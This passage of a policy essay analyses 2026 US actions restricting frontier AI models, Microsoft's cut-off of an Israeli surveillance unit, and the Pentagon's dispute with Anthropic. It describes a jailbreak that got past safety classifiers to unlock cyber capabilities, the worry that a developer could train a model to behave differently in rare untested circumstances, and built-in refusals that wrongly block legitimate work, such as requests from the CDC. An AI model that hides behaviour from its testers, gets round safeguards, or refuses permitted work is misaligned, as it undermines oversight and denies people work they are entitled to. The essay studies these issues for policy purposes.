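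Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for early government access to advanced AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

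One section of the executive order states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Commerce did not formally breach that provision on 12 June, because it used a different law and another clause preserves the departments' existing powers. But developers now knew that they might face a similar order if they declined a voluntary request.

Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and the company said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad release on 8 July.

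Like Planet Labs when the government asked it to withhold images of Iran, OpenAI had no formal order to challenge. It may have agreed that a gradual release was wise, but it had also just seen two of its main competitor's models taken offline in an evening.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation has different politics, but its *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the framework as a licensing system in practice. The description seems fair, because a developer that refuses risks losing its newest product and so has little choice.

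The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### How the order compares with a limited-operations directive

| | Limited-operations directive | The 12 June order |
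|---|---|---|
| Scope | Images of a particular area, from a Tier 2 or Tier 3 satellite | Two entire models, for all foreign nationals and all foreign destinations |
| Duration | The shortest time necessary, with no fixed maximum | "Until further notice", in practice 18 days |
| Written criteria | Published rules on the interest at risk, the smallest area and alternatives to a ban | A risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, with no published technical threshold |
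| Dispute procedure | Commerce can object, and the dispute can go to the President | No interagency review; Anthropic could apply for a licence or negotiate |
| Review | No clear right of appeal | No clear right of appeal, though a customer sued |

The two powers are most alike in the last row. The 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Satellite companies are hardly better off, though they can read the rules before they launch, and officials in other departments have a procedure for objecting.

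The satellite rule would also have required officials to compare the models with foreign ones. Kimi K2.7 was already a substitute for the capabilities the jailbreak unlocked, so restricting them would have achieved little. Mythos 5 is different because Anthropic describes it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. A test of foreign availability might therefore have supported controls on Mythos 5 while leaving Fable 5 online, but Commerce treated the two models alike.

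The nearest equivalent to the "smallest area" would have been to ban certain tasks, such as searching code for flaws, and leave the rest of Fable 5 available. Such a ban is harder to enforce than a boundary on a map, where a satellite company can reliably withhold every picture of a port. It depends on classifiers, and the government was worried that someone had got past them.

### Speed and published limits

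The best argument for a power to take models offline is that a provider cannot take back an answer once a model has given it. If a jailbreak really lets attackers use Mythos-level abilities, each day of debate gives them time to produce more working exploits. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case for stopping access first and judging the technical merits later.

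Suppose a shutdown costs Anthropic and its customers $50 million a day, and a major cyberattack would cost $10 billion. One day's shutdown is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than half a percentage point:

$50 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.005, or 0.5%.

Officials who have just seen an alarming demonstration might reasonably believe that a shutdown lowers the risk. After a few days of testing, they may learn that other models can do the same things, so the shutdown hardly lowers it. At $50 million a day, eighteen days cost $900 million. The argument for acting fast is therefore strongest at the start, and it does not justify an order with no end date.

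Without published limits, a developer also can't tell what it must do to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic believes no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If so, a rule that any jailbreak justifies withdrawal would stop nearly every release. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has neither a standard way to evaluate such risks nor proportionate remedies for them.

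Limits would also make it easier to tell a security decision from a political one. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that officials wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against that, since it suggests a wider worry about new models. But OpenAI still had a limited release after that request, whereas the order to Anthropic took two Claude models offline.

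Officials may object that a published threshold would tell attackers what to look for. That is a reason to keep some test questions secret, but the rules could still set an expiry date, a duty to give the developer the evidence and a deadline for consulting other departments without revealing anything about a jailbreak. The technical criteria could be fairly general. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Someone other than the developer would have to do the scoring, because Anthropic judged its own case to be minor.

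### The bills in Congress

Congress had not passed any such limits by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Developers would learn of an objection before customers had built products on the model, although the government would still need an emergency power for a jailbreak discovered three days after release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators might have settled the argument over the Amazon report in days, but most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months. Representative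 Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models in an emergency, according to *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, from Lieu's office. Anthropic showed in June that it could already shut a model down within hours, but it lacked a way to restrict the model for some users and not others.

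A new regulator with its own tests would give developers a clearer idea of what the government considers dangerous. But unless the final law also restricts the use of export controls, Commerce could bypass the regulator and send another letter. The Remote Access Security Act could make such letters easier to defend in court. Whichever law the government uses to restrict a model, the Center for American Progress wants the restriction to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

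## When the restricted customer is a military

A military can hide its work from a supplier that wants to restrict how its services are used, and the supplier's own government can punish the supplier for refusing to allow certain uses. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some services to an Israeli intelligence unit after newspapers reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain.

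### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft sells software, professional services, cloud storage and AI services such as translation to Israel's defence ministry on its standard terms. In May 2025, after employees raised concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the ministry had broken those terms or used the technology to harm people. Microsoft added that it could not see what customers did with software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in a government cloud supplied by other companies.

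According to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025), the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, jointly reported on 6 August that a military surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Nine days later Microsoft said that its standard terms prohibit storing calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians, and it hired a law firm to investigate.

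Microsoft searched its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, rather than listening to the recordings. Its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not open customers' content in this type of investigation. The records showed that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. These findings supported parts of the Guardian's report.

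Records like these can show how much data a customer stores but not what the data contains. For example, 1,000 terabytes can hold about 35 million hours of calls at ordinary telephone quality, or about 440,000 hours of high-definition video, which might come from drones watching a border. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. The failure to find evidence of a breach in May therefore did little to show that none had occurred, and Microsoft could enforce its rule only after someone talked to a journalist.

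On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services. Smith did not say how many subscriptions it disabled or what they were worth. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. No Azure for Apartheid, a protest group that had held a sit-in in Smith's office, complained in a statement reposted by techyes that "the vast majority" of the military contract remained.

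The cut-off came 50 days after the Guardian's report. Unit 8200 had apparently moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of publication and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud, according to intelligence sources in a Guardian article quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper. If the sources are right, the surveillance continued after Microsoft stopped the unit from using Azure for it.

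Microsoft could have prevented the files from being moved only by freezing them on the day of the report. That would have locked a military out of its own data based on a newspaper article, and other governments would have noticed. Microsoft's promise not to read customers' files has a similar justification, since hospitals and banks rely on it too. But a ban on mass surveillance is hard to enforce if the supplier never looks at the data. An inspector whom both sides had accepted in the contract could have checked the files without giving Microsoft a general right to read them.

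### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations by January 2026, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

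In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The following January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required similar wording in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

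On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws.

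The Pentagon's reasons came mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. Besides the refusal, Michael cited an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. But Anthropic had taken no action to stop the use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

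### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because each law has its own route for appeals. The law at issue in California concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had done so without first giving it a hearing. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with the company.

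The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 federal purchasing law that covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's systems therefore still stands under the 2018 law.

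The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, pointed out that the same list includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggests Congress meant deceptive acts. Her reading seems more natural, since almost every software company controls its product and declines to allow some uses.

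The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Hegseth's ultimatum supports that finding, because it offered to spare the company if it accepted the term. Lin reached a different conclusion, relying on Michael's complaints about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and on Hegseth's post accusing it of "arrogance".

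Both explanations may be partly right. The refusal probably triggered the exclusion, but it does not explain why Trump and Hegseth went so much further than that. Banning Claude from the housing finance agency, or banning a contractor from unrelated business with Anthropic, did nothing to protect a weapons system.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.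 These cases show that the full court is willing to overrule its panels, but not how often it denies such requests.

### Whether a supplier's influence is a danger

A buyer that depends on a service has good reason to fear that the provider could shut it off. Michael first told the California court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. In his next statement, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates to the model.

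The change was necessary because Anthropic has no such switch. The company gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor and then cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or turn it off. To change Claude's behaviour, it must train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

The appeals court still found a risk, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The court has a point. A military does depend on what its supplier decides to train, because refusing every update would soon leave it with an outdated model.

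But this kind of influence works slowly. If the Pentagon distrusts a new version, it can keep the old one while it runs more tests or looks for another supplier. It loses some capability but does not lose the model in the middle of a battle. The argument is therefore a good reason to avoid depending on one developer for the long term, but a weaker reason to exclude Anthropic before giving it a chance to respond.

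Hidden behaviour is harder to dismiss, because a developer could train a model to fail only in rare circumstances that the tests do not include. An article in Lawfare describes the government's concern that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into Claude to carry out its own policies. Any developer could do this, though, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models. Anthropic differed from other developers in that the Pentagon no longer trusted it, and the company had openly given its reasons for refusing.

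### What other companies agreed to

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. His January memo applied to every contract for AI services, so OpenAI, Google and others would have faced the same demand for "any lawful use" in new contracts, though they may have obtained exceptions.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In a leaked message to his staff, summarised in the California ruling, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". Amodei was an angry rival, so his message is weak evidence of the contract's terms. A safety layer that can refuse requests could restrict the Pentagon more than Anthropic's contract did, but one that the Pentagon can switch off might restrict it hardly at all.

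A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the court records in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) compares the dispute to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for that work after employees protested.

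### Who should decide what a military may do

The Pentagon's position is that elected leaders, who do not include Amodei, decide how the country fights, within laws that Congress writes and courts enforce. Companies that make missiles do not approve the targets, and if every software supplier added its own limits, a commander would have to follow dozens of separate sets of rules. Soldiers also need to know that a tool will work. Another article in Lawfare criticizes how the administration acted but acknowledges that Claude raises some real concerns about reliability for the government.

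Anthropic accepts that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argues that a government's right to do something does not oblige a particular company to help. Its lawyer told the appeals court in May that the Pentagon could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the Pentagon's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

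The case for deferring to the government differs between the two limits. The limit on autonomous weapons rests partly on a technical judgement, which the company that trained the model is well placed to make. The Pentagon could test Claude and reach its own conclusion, but ignoring the company's warning would be reckless. The limit on surveillance rests on the view that the law has fallen behind the technology, a political judgement that would normally be left to Congress. Yet voters can correct only the surveillance they know about, so the argument for deferring to elected officials is weakest when a secret programme targets the voters themselves.

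These positions are compatible as long as the company can decline to sell and the government can decline to buy. The conflict comes from the penalty. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions". Taking that as $2 billion, the penalty made refusing the clause 20 times as expensive:

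$2 billion ÷ $100 million = 20.

The actual cost is probably much lower, since the California court blocked the broadest measures. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the government also acknowledged in that case that contractors may still use Claude in commercial work. But a smaller company might not survive long enough to win in court. Henderson warned that whichever supplier replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. That would leave the Pentagon with suppliers that do not tell it when a product is unfit for a task.

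### Why classified copies remove the supplier's view and its switch

A classified network has no connection to the public internet, so a supplier outside it cannot receive the military's requests to a model or send a command to stop the model. Only people with security clearances who work for the government or its contractors can see the requests. A military has good reason for this arrangement, because its requests could reveal its plans.

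| Where the system runs | What the supplier can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own commercial service | Requests and answers | The next request, or the whole account |
| Microsoft's commercial cloud | Amount, type and location of services, but not content, by its own policy | Subscriptions |
| Claude Gov on Pentagon systems | Nothing directly | Only the supply of new versions |
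| Software on the customer's own servers | Usually nothing | Usually only updates and support |

An installed copy of Claude is therefore more like a delivered satellite picture or an exported chip than like a hosted service. Anthropic's two limits applied to Claude Gov only as promises in a contract. The company could find out whether the Pentagon kept those promises only through leaks or remarks by contractors. That also explains why an executive's question about one operation mattered so much to both sides.

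### Contract terms, audits and built-in refusals

More precise contracts would help even without a switch. A contract could define "mass surveillance" as collecting data on Americans in bulk without a warrant, and a ban on autonomous weapons could require a person to approve each strike. The parties would also need to agree on exceptions in advance, because asking for permission in real time would be unworkable under fire. Michael claimed that Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to do this by telephone.

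The contract should also specify what happens after a breach. A supplier could give up any right to cut off access immediately and instead stop delivering new versions after a notice period. A period of six months seems realistic, since Trump and Hegseth allowed that long to phase Claude out. The buyer would then not have to fear losing the model during an operation, and the supplier could still leave.

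An audit could show whether a breach had occurred. Claude Gov already records a risk score for each prompt, though Anthropic cannot see the scores. An inspector with a security clearance could read a sample of the records and tell the company only whether the Pentagon had kept to the limits. If 1% of sessions broke a rule, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time:

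1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If only 0.1% did, the chance falls to 26%. Random samples are also a poor way to find mass surveillance, because one session might set up a program that searches millions of records. The inspector should instead start with the highest risk scores and the largest databases. The inspector could be the Pentagon's own inspector general, who would have access but works inside the department, or staff of a congressional committee, who would be more independent.

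Of these measures, only built-in refusals can prevent a use on a closed network. A developer trains the model to decline certain requests, and every copy of the model retains that training. But the refusals depend on the information the user provides, which may not show whether the people in a database are Americans or whether an officer will review the list of targets the model produces.

Refusals also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this. As with false alarms on commercial services, even rare errors become likely over many requests. If a military model wrongly refused one request in 1,000, an operation that took 500 requests to plan would have about a 39% chance of at least one wrongful refusal.

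Officers could tolerate that if they could override a refusal and the system recorded each override for the inspector. They could then breach the restriction deliberately, but the inspector would have evidence of it.

The developer should disclose every such refusal and let the Pentagon test it before use, which would remove the fear of undisclosed guardrails. But the appeals ruling makes this approach riskier for suppliers. If "manipulate" doesn't require a bad motive, even a fully disclosed refusal could count as denying a function. Getting the Pentagon to agree to the refusals in the contract would offer some protection, but perhaps not for long. The Pentagon had used Claude under Anthropic's two limits for about two years before it called the company a risk.
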